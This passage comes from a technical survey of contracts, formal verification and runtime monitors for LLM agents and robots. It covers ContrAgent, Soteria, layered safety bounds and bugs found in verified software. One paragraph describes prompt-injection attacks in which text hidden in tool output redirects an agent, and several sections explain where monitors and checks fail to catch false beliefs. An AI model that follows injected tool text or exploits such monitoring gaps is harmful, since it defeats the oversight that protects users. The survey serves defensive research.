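- `Call(refund)`: the agent calls the refund tool.
- `Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42`: the amount in the call is at most 42.
- `Cnt(refund) ≤ 2`: the agent has made at most two refund calls.
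- `OutHas(tool, pattern)`: the tool's result contains text that matches a pattern.

A program evaluates each predicate by matching text or counting, without a language model. A contract's assumption may mention only what the environment controls, such as tool results, user messages and permissions. Its guarantee may also mention the agent's own calls.

In the worked refund example, the assumption is "true". The guarantee requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits each refund to $42. If the agent obtains approval and then proposes a $50 refund, the verdict changes from ACTIVE to FAIL and ContrAgent blocks the call. The verdict also becomes FAIL if the session ends without an approval. It cannot become IDLE, because the assumption cannot fail.

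A contract with a real assumption might require the policy service to return a valid limit. ContrAgent can check that the service returned a number. If the service returns 420 instead of 42, the result still passes that check, so the verdict stays ACTIVE and the $50 refund goes through.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on SOPBench, a benchmark of written procedures in seven customer-service domains, with 40 tasks per domain and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

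| How the agent receives the procedure | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% |
| In its instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent checks each call | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the agent that had the procedure in its instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, although the share of permitted tasks completed fell to 68%.

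The researchers also replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, and the contracts caught 75.1% of them. To test whether misread predicates explained the misses, they supplied the correct value of the most influential predicate, which records whether the agent's main action succeeded. This raised the share caught only to 75.4%, so nearly all the misses came from missing rules. The result is good evidence that a program can read actions from a log almost without error.

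ContrAgent did less well on rules that depended on meaning or on facts outside the log. On R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded runs, it caught 87% of the unsafe ones. Whether the runs it missed were unsafe depended on the meaning of the text. For another benchmark, the researchers wrote 37 rules that can be checked from tool names, arguments and call order, and left out the rules that need facts from the database.

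The researchers also replayed attacks in which text hidden in a tool's output tries to redirect the agent. The contracts block a call with side effects if its target came from a tool's output, the user never named that target, and the target is not legitimate for the task. This cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. Blocking these calls would be harder in a deployed system, because the researchers took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only changed what the agent told the user, and a false report that a resident is asleep would belong to this group.

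Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software. The researchers state that ContrAgent relies on the surrounding framework to report events faithfully, and that a language model helped write the contracts, which people reviewed. For the evening rounds, ContrAgent could enforce the rule about `skip_check` exactly. But it would also allow the agent to skip the unconscious mother, because `read_status` did return `asleep`.

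### Soteria: plans that a verifier checks first

ContrAgent judges one call at a time, so it may stop an agent at a point from which the task can no longer succeed. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan in a small programming language before it calls any tool. Dafny, the program verifier that Benjumea and colleagues used for their inspection robot, then checks the plan against two kinds of contract.

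A *tool contract* has a precondition and a postcondition. A payment tool may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and promise to return a confirmation number. A *policy specification* is a first-order formula about the whole run, such as the airline rule that an agent must check for flights already flown before it cancels a reservation:

for every call c that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation and returned "no flights flown".

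Dafny tries to prove that every call in the plan meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it satisfies the policy. One plan looks up a reservation, calculates the hours since booking and cancels if the answer is 24 or less. Dafny rejects this plan because it never checks whether any flights have already been flown. The error message goes back to the language model, which has up to eight attempts to repair the plan.

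This follows the basic assume-guarantee rule, with the plan as M1 and the tools as M2. The proof assumes that the tools meet their postconditions. At run time, a monitor tests each result against its tool's postcondition and aborts the run if the test fails. This discharges the assumption only where a violation would show in the returned value. If the airline's database has not yet recorded this morning's flight, the check returns "no flights flown" and the agent cancels a partly used reservation, but the run still conforms.

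One of the printed plans allows insured passengers to cancel only for reasons of health or weather, but the formula that the monitor enforces allows them to cancel for any reason. This may just be a simplification. He and colleagues could easily require the recorded reason to be "health", though the rule would still depend on the passenger reporting the reason truthfully.

The monitor also has to check the agent's calls, because the proof covers only the plan and the language model may depart from it. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini, 80% of runs conformed when the agent had verified plans but no monitor, and 100% conformed when it had both.

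Across 207 tasks and four language models, Soteria violated no specification, while no competing method avoided violations on more than 93% of tasks. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because He and colleagues counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces. It shows that the monitor works, but not that the formulas capture the policy. The researchers also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

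Task completion is a more independent measure, because the benchmarks supply their own scoring:

| Benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Soteria | No checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 88.0% | 64.0% |
| Retail customer service | 90.4% | 53.5% |
| File and document tasks | 18.6% | 30.2% |

Planning helped a lot in customer service but hurt on the file tasks, although more than half of the unchecked agent's successes there broke a rule. The gains were less certain with a smaller model. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three attempts per plan, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, completed 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

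### Contracts with a probability attached

Leoveanu-Condrei's software estimates how often a language model fulfils the contract around each call by measuring the fraction of independent runs in which every check passes. To simplify reporting, he groups related checks into families and multiplies the families' pass rates as if the families were independent, though he notes that they may not be. If three families each pass 90% of the time, this gives 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, but the true rate at which all three pass could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9.

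This is the probability that the output passes the checks, which may differ from the probability that it is right. The difference matters most when an input fails a precondition, because the software can then ask the language model to correct the input or fill in missing fields. If the precondition requires a resident's state to be `asleep` or `awake` and the record is blank, the model may supply `asleep`. The precondition then holds and the call can count as a success, but the assumption has not been discharged, because nobody has looked at the resident.

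Leoveanu-Condrei also treats two agents that satisfy the same contracts as functionally equivalent with respect to those contracts. If the contracts test only the answer's format, an agent that reports `asleep` for everyone is equivalent in this sense to one that reads the messages carefully. He publishes no measured success rates, so we don't yet know how useful the estimates are.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) promises that a contract holds with probability at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, over windows of k steps, as summarised in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

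If p = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and k = 20, the engineer must be 95% confident that at least 99% of 20-step windows contain no violation. By the rule of three, that takes about 300 windows without a violation, or 6,000 steps, provided the windows are independent, which windows from the same conversation seldom are. A 200-step session contains ten windows, so adding up their failure rates guarantees a session without a violation only 90% of the time.

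Bhardwaj's contracts combine preconditions, hard and soft invariants, and governance rules, which a monitor evaluates against the state it observes. Bensalem and colleagues report that they detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. He and colleagues included the framework among their competing methods and measured the share of the 50 airline tasks that each agent finished without violating a specification:

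| Model | No contracts | Agent Behavioral Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 84% |

The first row differs by 13 tasks. The others differ by one to three tasks, which could be chance. A rival team configured the framework and scored it with its own formulas, so the test may understate what the contracts can do. But the test does show that a value of p measured with one model may not apply to another.

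### Three layers that support each other

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the facts it would need become available at different times. Their example is a robot in a home for elderly people. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on each resident, bring water if needed and disturb nobody during rest periods. Three layers check the robot's plan:

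| Layer | When it checks | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | An authorised person made the request | The plan carries out the request and breaks no policy | Rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours |
| Operational | After sensing, before and during movement | The user layer's guarantee | The robot acts only in conditions for which engineers have certified it | Blocks Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
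| Functional | While the robot moves | The operational layer's guarantee | No collisions and limited contact force | Stops when a resident steps into the corridor |

Each guarantee discharges the next layer's assumption, as in the basic rule, but holds only with some probability. Bensalem and colleagues claim that any safe design needs at least these three stages. Their argument is reasonable for robots but fits an agent that issues refunds less well, because that agent has no movement for the functional layer to control.

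This is also the only one of the five proposals that puts a fact about the world into a guarantee. The operational layer estimates the state of the surroundings from sensor data and uses the estimate to decide whether the robot may act. The functional layer assumes that the surroundings are actually within the certified conditions. The probability that the operational guarantee fails therefore includes the chance that the estimate is wrong.

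Nobody has measured that probability. Bensalem and colleagues use 0.90 for the operational layer as an illustration. They cite evidence that language models without a dedicated checker miss 12.24% of questions outside their permitted subject, and 70.72% when someone disguises the questions. Those figures measure errors on text, so they are weak evidence of how often a robot misjudges a corridor.

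### What the layers add up to

Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. The system is safe if all three hold. As with the ten input predicates, the failure probabilities can simply be added, whether or not the failures are independent:

P(safe) ≥ 1 − (1 − p_U) − (1 − p_O) − (1 − p_F) = p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.

If each layer holds with probability 0.99, the failure probabilities add up to at most 0.03, so the system is safe with probability at least 0.97.

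If each layer holds with probability 0.6, the formula gives a lower bound of 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, which is uninformative because probabilities are never negative. The probability that all three layers hold can in fact be zero. Out of ten runs, for example, the user layer could fail in runs 1 to 4, the operational layer in runs 5 to 8, and the functional layer in runs 9, 10, 1 and 2. Each layer then holds in six runs, but no run is safe. When all three layers are equally likely to hold, the formula gives a positive lower bound only if each holds with probability above two thirds.

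| Probability for each layer | Worst case | Independent failures | All layers fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.970 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.6 |
| 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 (the robot example) | 0.77 | 0.787 | 0.90 |

The system cannot be safer than its weakest layer. If the operational layer in the robot example drops to 0.75, the bound falls from 0.77 to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 0.99 brings it only to 0.73.

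An engineer can get a better figure by measuring the operational layer only on runs in which the user guarantee held, and the functional layer only on runs in which both earlier guarantees held. Multiplying the three layers' rates then gives the exact probability that the system is safe, again without assuming independence. If each layer scores 0.6 when measured this way, the product is 0.216, instead of no useful bound. For the robot, Bensalem and colleagues multiply 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 to get 0.857. The 0.94 and 0.96 are guesses based on the assumption that the later layers do better once the user layer has removed bad plans.

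Another of the paper's formulas is dangerous to use because it can overstate safety. It adds to the worst-case figure the probability that each pair of layers fails together, and the paper presents the result as a lower bound when it is an upper bound. Suppose all three layers rely on one language model, which makes them fail on the same 5% of runs. The system is then safe 95% of the time, but the formula gives 3 × 0.95 − 2 + 3 × 0.05 = 1. The same error appears on a smaller scale in the worked example, where the "lower bound" of 0.830 is higher than the exact value of 0.826 that the paper calculates from the same inputs. That 0.826 also differs from the supposedly exact 0.857, so the illustrative numbers cannot all describe one robot.

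Bensalem and colleagues call their bounds "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates", and they set out what is missing:

- *Dependent data.* Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier steps, and the same instruction may produce different plans. Standard sampling theory requires independent samples. Some methods tolerate dependence, but none yet handles dependent steps, several different layers and a shared language model all at once.
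- *Growing uncertainty.* If the engineer knows each layer's probability only to within 0.02, their sum is uncertain by up to 0.06.
- *Shared failures.* If several layers use the same model, the sum remains a valid bound, but it may be too pessimistic to certify a system that is safe enough.
- *Small violations.* The researchers would like a guarantee to weaken in proportion when its assumption is only slightly false, but this needs a measure of the distance between two meanings, which nobody has for language.
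- *Several agents.* The user layer checks a request from one person. It does not check what other agents tell the robot.

The last gap resembles the rescue robots' problem, in which the lifting robot believed a false report from the searcher.

### Why actions and not beliefs?

The five proposals differ in how they express a promise, but they treat beliefs in much the same way:

| Proposal | What it takes as given | What it promises | Who checks the assumption | Does it cover the truth of beliefs? |
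|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | Stated conditions on tool results, messages and permissions | Tool calls follow rules on order, number and content | A monitor, by matching text | No |
| Soteria | Tools meet their postconditions | Tool calls follow the formulas | A monitor, from the returned values | No |
| Leoveanu-Condrei's layer | Inputs pass the preconditions | Outputs pass the checks at an estimated rate | The software, which may let the model edit the input | No |
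| Agent Behavioral Contracts | Preconditions hold | Constraints hold with probability p over k steps | A monitor, from the observed state | No |
| Three layers | An authorised person made the request | Permitted plan, certified conditions, safe movement | The user layer, and then each layer for the next | In principle, through an unmeasured probability |

The likely reason is that the software which carries out a tool call can record it exactly, so a program can check the record against a rule, whereas a record of the resident's status contains only what someone entered. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) offers some support for this beyond the five proposals. Among the properties that an engineer might demand of an agent, Barke and Murali found rules about tool inputs, permissions and the order of calls in related work. They mark a rule about the agent's belief in its justification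 for an irreversible action as an extension of existing work or their own speculation, and they describe the logic of knowledge and belief as "less explored".

Actions are sometimes hard to record. Barke and Murali describe an agent that acquires a resource and then hands the work to a sub-agent. One log may show the agent releasing the resource before the sub-agent started, and another may show the release after the sub-agent finished. Both are reasonable summaries of the same run, but only the first satisfies the rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without releasing it in between. A log also has to include the relevant events. If it contains only emails, a rule about reading and answering them will not catch an agent that leaks a password between the two steps.

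Barke and Murali also suggest two rules about beliefs, both of which a program could check against a log. The first lets an agent act on a belief only if the belief follows from what the agent has observed. The evening-rounds agent satisfies this rule because the record says `asleep`. The second requires an agent to stop acting on a belief once later evidence contradicts it. This would help if a nurse then recorded that the mother was not responding, but not if no such evidence arrived. An agent can satisfy both rules and still act on a false belief, because the rules concern only whether the belief is justified.

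Contracts on actions can still influence which beliefs an agent relies on. Soteria's formulas can require a value to come from a particular tool, and ContrAgent has a predicate for the time since an event. The care home could therefore forbid `skip_check` unless a nurse had checked on the resident within the last hour and reported them asleep. The home would then depend on the nurse's observations instead of the daughter's message, and it can check those observations by sending a second nurse to a sample of the residents.

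## What can be guaranteed after an assumption has failed?

A care home that trusts only a nurse's observations will give its agent fewer false beliefs, but the nurse will be wrong on some nights. The conditional guarantee then holds vacuously and gives no information about what the agent does. The problem is worse when the assumption covers a whole run, as in "the agent never believes `safe` while the gap is unsafe". A single false belief breaks that assumption, and the proof then guarantees nothing for the rest of the run, even if every later belief is true.

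This freedom can do damage in *reactive synthesis*, where a tool generates a program from a formula of the form "if A then G". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If 100 arrive, the generated program may serve no planes at all, because the formula allows it. A human programmer is less likely to write such a program on purpose, but a proof of the same formula would not rule it out.

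An engineer who wants to know more can detect the failure while the system is running, prove a weaker guarantee that still holds afterward, or redesign the agent so that its safety depends on fewer or weaker assumptions.

### Monitoring the model of the environment

When engineers limit which inputs AJPF's substitute environment can deliver, each exclusion is an assumption about the world. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) write these exclusions as a *trace expression*, a formula that describes which sequences of events may occur. They generate both the substitute environment for AJPF and a monitor that checks the real environment from this expression. This links assurance during development to assurance during operation. Engineers often keep the two apart, as Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) complain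 in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the idea on a cruise-control agent with four input predicates: `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_brakes` and `driver_accelerates`. They proved that once the car has believed `safe`, it always either believes it is braking or will believe `safe` again at some point.

| Substitute environment | States | Time (min:s) |
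|---|---|---|
| Any combination, written by hand | 949 | 18:55 |
| Any combination, generated from a trace expression | 949 | 20:04 |
| The driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals | 355 | 4:45 |

They then changed the agent so that it always obeyed the driver. The property does not hold for this agent in general, because a driver who keeps accelerating can stop the car from ever braking. AJPF still proved it in the third environment, where drivers never accelerate into danger. In a motorway simulator, where the driver could do anything, the researchers made the car crash. The monitor logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration and identified the assumption that the driver had broken.

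A monitor of this kind is most useful during testing, when engineers can correct the assumption, repeat the proof and test again. After deployment, something also has to act on the warning. Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a person or a fail-safe system, while Dennis's keynote paper, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, leaves the choice open. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020), each rule that the agent checks about itself can include a repair, such as replacing a software component with another that does the same job, but the agent checks only the conditions its designer thought of.

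### Which assumptions can a monitor check?

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, later added a more readable language with three kinds of constraint:

- *When*: the car believes `driver_accelerates` only while it believes `safe`.
- *Before*: the car believes `driver_accelerates` at some point before it believes `at_speed_limit`.
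- *Cause*: an action makes the agent gain or lose a belief.

The *before* example shows why monitoring is useful. The cruise-control agent can reach the speed limit just by accelerating, so the assumption is false in ordinary driving, and a monitor would probably report this on the first test drive.

The monitor receives an event only when the environment adds a belief, the environment removes a belief, or the agent acts. The *when* constraint therefore compares one belief with another. If the radar wrongly supplies `safe` and the driver accelerates, the combination is permitted and the monitor raises no alarm. If the radar fails to report a safe gap and the driver accelerates, the monitor raises an alarm although nobody is in danger. For the satellite, an engineer could write the *cause* constraint that switching fuel lines makes the agent stop believing `broken(T)`, but the abstraction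 engine withdraws that belief whether or not the repair has worked, so the monitor would never raise an alarm.

| Assumption | Can a monitor check it? | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors never report both pedals at once | Yes | The inputs themselves |
| Each reading is less than a second old | Yes | Timestamps and a reliable clock |
| The radar sends a reading every two seconds | Yes | A clock |
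| The radar will eventually send another reading | No | No wait is long enough to show that it is false |
| The gap is safe whenever the agent believes `safe` | Partly | A second measurement of the gap |
| The component wrongly supplies `safe` in at most 0.1% of cases | Not from the inputs alone | Many cases with known answers |

*Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, Schuler's plan for a doctoral thesis that has no results yet, makes a similar distinction. A program can check timestamps and explicit policies directly. Other assumptions need statistical tests or evidence from before deployment, for example that a network's confidence scores match its error rate, or that its labels have the meaning used in the rules.

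A second source helps only if it does not share the first one's faults. The inspection robot's safety agent and navigation software used the same laser scans, so comparing their distances would not reveal a faulty scanner. Suppose a radar and a camera are each wrong about whether the gap is safe 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in only 0.01% of cases, but they disagree in 1.98%. The monitor therefore raises about 200 alarms for every error it misses, and the disagreement alone does not show which sensor is wrong.

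The monitor may also miss events. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, deal with this by attaching probabilities to the events that could fill a gap. In their example, a Mars rover receives a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover is acting autonomously, 90% of the messages are simple pings, 5% order maximum speed, 3% order a stop and 2% order low speed. If one message is lost, the rover is still in autonomous mode with probability 90%. Suppose the next message is "keep", which Earth sends only to a rover in one of the other three modes. The rover can then exclude autonomous mode, and if "keep" is equally likely in the other three, the lost message ordered maximum speed with probability 50%. The rover can also ask other rovers nearby what they received. The monitor's verdict is then a probability, and its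 accuracy depends on the engineer's figures for the messages.

### Guarantees that weaken gradually

To limit the harm a failed assumption causes, an engineer has to prove something about how the agent behaves after the failure, because detecting the failure does not do this.

Suppose a cruise-control program assumes that the sensors never report both pedals at once. A sticking pedal sensor breaks this assumption now and then. On every other step, `safe` is accurate and the program accelerates only if it receives `safe`. Here are four ways to write the program, and the number of steps on which the car could accelerate at an unsafe gap as a result:

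| What the program does when it receives both pedals | After one such report | After three |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the report as braking | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats its last command for one step | At most 1 | At most 3 |
| Restarts, holding its last command for five steps | At most 5 | At most 15 |
| Freezes on its last command | No limit | No limit |

All four programs satisfy the statement "if the sensors never report both pedals, the car never accelerates at an unsafe gap". The ordinary proof therefore does not distinguish them, although the differences between them matter to a passenger.

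Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, change the logic so that it can exclude the last program. In ordinary temporal logic, □p ("always p") is either true or false. They give it five values, from best to worst:

| How often p is true | Value of □p |
|---|---|
| At every step | 1111 |
| At all but finitely many steps | 0111 |
| At infinitely many steps, and false at infinitely many | 0011 |
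| At some steps, but only finitely many | 0001 |
| At no step | 0000 |

The formula "if □p then □q" is fully true when the value of □q is at least as high as the value of □p. Otherwise it takes the value of □q. So if the assumption fails only finitely often, the formula is fully true only if the guarantee also fails only finitely often. Let p stand for "the sensors do not report both pedals" and q for "the car is not accelerating at an unsafe gap". After one faulty report, □p has the value 0111. The first three programs give □q a value of at least 0111, so the formula stays fully true. Under the fourth, the value of □q drops to 0011 if the gap keeps changing between safe and unsafe. The formula then also has the value 0011, which still shows how far the guarantee holds.

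Engineers can apply this logic to any formula they have already written in temporal logic, without adding weights or penalties. Checking a program takes longer, because the running time can grow with powers of 5 instead of 2 as the formula gets longer. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) identifies a fragment of the logic that needs smaller automata, the state machines used in the check. *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2023) extends the idea to agents that act as a team, and Zimmermann's *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) extends it to systems with probabilities. Zimmermann's version seems closest to what a learned input component needs, because such a component fails at some rate for as long as it runs.

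The five values, however, do not distinguish a program that accelerates unsafely once from one that does so a million times, as long as the unsafe acceleration eventually stops. In *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, Bloem, Greimel and colleagues instead look for the program with the smallest ratio of system errors to environment errors. In the example, the worst-case ratios are 0, 1, 5 and infinity. The ratio is more informative for a car that drives for an hour, but the designer has to define what counts as an error and how much weight each one gets.

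The same analysis applies to false beliefs. If the cruise-control agent decides afresh at each step, one false `safe` can cause at most one unsafe decision. But the rescue robot stored its conclusions permanently and never returned to a square it had recorded as empty, so a single miss could ruin the whole search. A designer can limit the damage by giving stored beliefs an expiry date, though the agent must then check the same things again.

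An agent can also tolerate some errors without losing any guarantees. Bloem and colleagues describe Ehlers and Topcu's work on *k-resilience*, which requires a program to keep its guarantees despite up to k violations of its assumptions, provided it has enough time to recover before the next ones. Suppose the car accelerates only after three consecutive reports of `safe`. While the gap stays unsafe, two false reports in a row do no harm. But if the gap has just become unsafe after two true reports of `safe`, one false report makes the car accelerate. The rule also fails if a smear on the lens causes the same error in a hundred consecutive images.

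Bloem and colleagues point out that a system may also cause its own assumption to fail. They compare this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, then keeps the promise by injuring one. An agent can do something similar without bad intentions, as when the robot makes its own scanner inaccurate by speeding up. Abadi and Lamport's stepwise contracts rule this out when the assumption and the guarantee are both safety properties. Another remedy is to require that the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does, although Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong.

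### Depending on fewer beliefs

Under the care robot's original plan, a false `asleep(resident)` leaves an unconscious resident without help indefinitely. A designer could replace the plan with these:

```
new belief unresponsive(resident) : does not believe asleep(resident)
    <- call_for_help
new belief unresponsive(resident) : believes asleep(resident)
    <- touch_arm, wait one minute, check response again
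new belief still_unresponsive(resident) : no condition
    <- call_for_help
```

A false `asleep(resident)` now delays the call by about a minute. AJPF could check that the robot always calls for help once it believes `still_unresponsive(resident)`, and the result would not depend on what the daughter wrote or how a language model read it.

The new design still relies on an input predicate, whether the resident has responded, but only one kind of error is dangerous. The robot could mistake a voice on the television for her answer. If it misses a real answer, a nurse makes an unnecessary visit. The home can test this predicate by asking volunteers to lie still while the television is on, which is far easier than collecting hundreds of messages about unconscious residents.

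The general method is to choose a safe default action and require a positive belief before the agent does anything else. This doesn't work for every agent. A car can usually slow down, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. For an agent that ranks its options, false alarms and omissions may both be unsafe. In the brake-failure example, either could send the aircraft towards the staff member.

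### Acting on the worst compatible state

Some inputs are estimates, such as a distance, and these usually narrow down the true state even when they are wrong. Suppose a camera estimates the gap at 40 metres, and past errors show that the true gap could be anywhere from 28 to 44. A car that needs 30 metres should then behave as if the gap were 28. Miao and colleagues apply this idea to cruise control and lane keeping:

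1. Before the car is in use, they drive it in a simulator for three hours, in 20 weather settings and on three roads, and record 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states.
2. They train a Bayesian neural network on 80% of the pairs. The weights of such a network are random, so asking it many times about one estimate gives many candidate true states.
3. While the car is driving, a program discards candidates that lie outside a region in which a controller with perfect perception can always keep the car safe.
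4. Of the remaining candidates, the program chooses the riskiest. Risk rises as the car gets closer to the vehicle ahead, closer to the edge of the lane, or more sharply angled across it.
5. The controller receives the readings that a perfect sensor would give in that state.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe under two main conditions. The true state must always be among the candidates, and any command that keeps the car safe in a riskier state must also keep it safe in a less risky one.

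The second condition is plausible for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for a gap of 28 metres also brakes hard enough for 40. It is harder to satisfy for steering, because if the candidates include a car near the left edge of the lane and one near the right edge, steering that keeps one in the lane could push the other out. The condition also does not cover anything outside the model, such as a vehicle close behind a car that brakes sharply.

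The researchers tested three steering methods on three roads in six kinds of weather, which makes 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real perception software, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The correction helped some steering methods much more than others:

| Steering method | Unsafe scenarios before correction | Safe after correction |
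|---|---|---|
| Modified Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Modified Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic control | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to the true state not being among the candidates. Such misses break the first condition of their theorem, but they probably don't fully explain the failures. On test data, the candidates included the true state only 91.2% of the time. If misses were independent, a run of 100 images would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing none, so most of the successful runs must also have broken the condition, unless the misses were heavily concentrated in a few runs. The theorem therefore doesn't account for most of the 33 successes, and the evidence for them comes from simulation. The large differences between steering methods suggest that the controller matters as well as the perception software, although each method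 also takes the car through different positions, which changes the images.

### The price of caution

A correction could keep a car safe by stopping it, so Miao and colleagues also measured how much theirs slowed the car down. In the scenarios it completed safely, the corrected car took between 1.0% and 5.2% longer than a car with perfect perception. The slowdown was small because a camera's estimate usually excludes most of the dangerous states. On one bend the set of candidates widened, and the car steered more sharply than it needed to.

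The number of needless interventions rises quickly when the input excludes very little. Suppose the care robot speaks to each of 30 residents once a night, and all of them are asleep. A robot that ignored `asleep` and called for help whenever it got no answer would make 30 needless calls a night, or about 11,000 a year. If there is one real emergency that year, the nurses will have stopped trusting the robot's calls long before it happens. The version that touches the resident's arm avoids most of these calls, but it wakes people who were sleeping well. The monitor for the taxiing aircraft has the same problem, since it is almost certain to abort if the run is long enough.

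A message from a relative is an extreme case. When a daughter writes "Mum's fine, just sleeping", she may be mistaken, and the resident could be asleep, awake or unconscious. Unconsciousness is the worst of these, so a robot that always acted on the worst case would call for help whatever the message said. To do better, the designer would have to rule out unconsciousness with some probability, which requires the error rate that the care home could not measure. A heart monitor or a nurse at the bedside can rule it out directly, and the robot can then let the resident sleep.

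## What does the proof tell anyone when the contract cannot be verified?

A care home can rely on a nurse or a heart monitor instead of a relative's message, but many agents will go into use with at least one assumption that nobody has verified. For years, engineers have used formally verified compilers, operating-system kernels and server software whose proofs also rest on assumptions, and other researchers have looked hard for the faults that remained.

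### Where verified software has failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Each has a machine-checked proof. The team found the bugs by reading the code and disturbing the servers' network and disk traffic.

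| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 | A server expects each request to arrive in one piece, and crashes if it arrives in two |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a client program can never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success after the prover has crashed |

(The paper mentions four bugs in the tools but describes three, which gives the total of 16.) None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with each other, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes there.

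One of the Chapar bugs shows how a correct proof and a wrong answer can coexist. Chapar's servers sent each other updates over a type of connection that can lose or repeat packets, but the proof assumed a reliable network:

1. Client A stores "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers A's first packet again. The server applies it again, so the first key goes back to "NA".
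4. Client C reads "Reply" and then "NA", an answer to a request that seems never to have existed.

Chapar's developers correctly replied that the property they had proved holds whenever the network behaves as the proof assumes, but client C still got the wrong data.

Verdi had a fault closer to the proved part. The Coq proof assistant had generated, from verified code, a function that lists the entries a lagging server has missed. The function calls itself once for each entry, so when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, it ran out of memory and crashed the server building the list. The proof covered the contents of the list but not the memory needed to build it. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the 11 bugs outside the proof because they attribute it to the environment in which the code runs, though that distinction may not help a user whose server has crashed.

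The bugs in the specifications and tools did not harm the running servers, but they weakened the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers answered that their specification had never promised such filtering. In the Chapar client, a programmer meant to check that a photo existed once its announcement had appeared, but the check tested the announcement instead, so it was always true. The worst combination was in IronFleet's tools, where the bundled prover could not start because it was packaged with incompatible libraries. The program that ran the prover ignored the crash and reported that any file was verified, even one that asserted a falsehood.

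Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested C compilers by compiling each randomly generated program with several compilers and comparing the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the source code. The researchers found six cases in which it silently produced wrong code, one of which made a program report that −1 was larger than a value that could only be 0 or 1. All six came from the front end, which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The developers had assumed that the next tool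 would reject numbers that were too large, and it did. The researchers also found a handful of crashes. Fonseca and colleagues count 11 bugs in CompCert in total.

Every other compiler had bugs in the middle part, where the program is rearranged to run faster. About six years of processor time spent on testing found none in that part of CompCert. The random programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the tests are not evidence about those. CompCert's main developer responded to the reports by extending the proof to some of the front end, which had previously been assumed correct.

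seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Its developers report no functional correctness defect in its 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed that proof in 2009, and small defects in every class of unverified code. This is the project's own account. The project also publishes a list of what the proofs take as given, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

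| Assumption | Detail |
|---|---|
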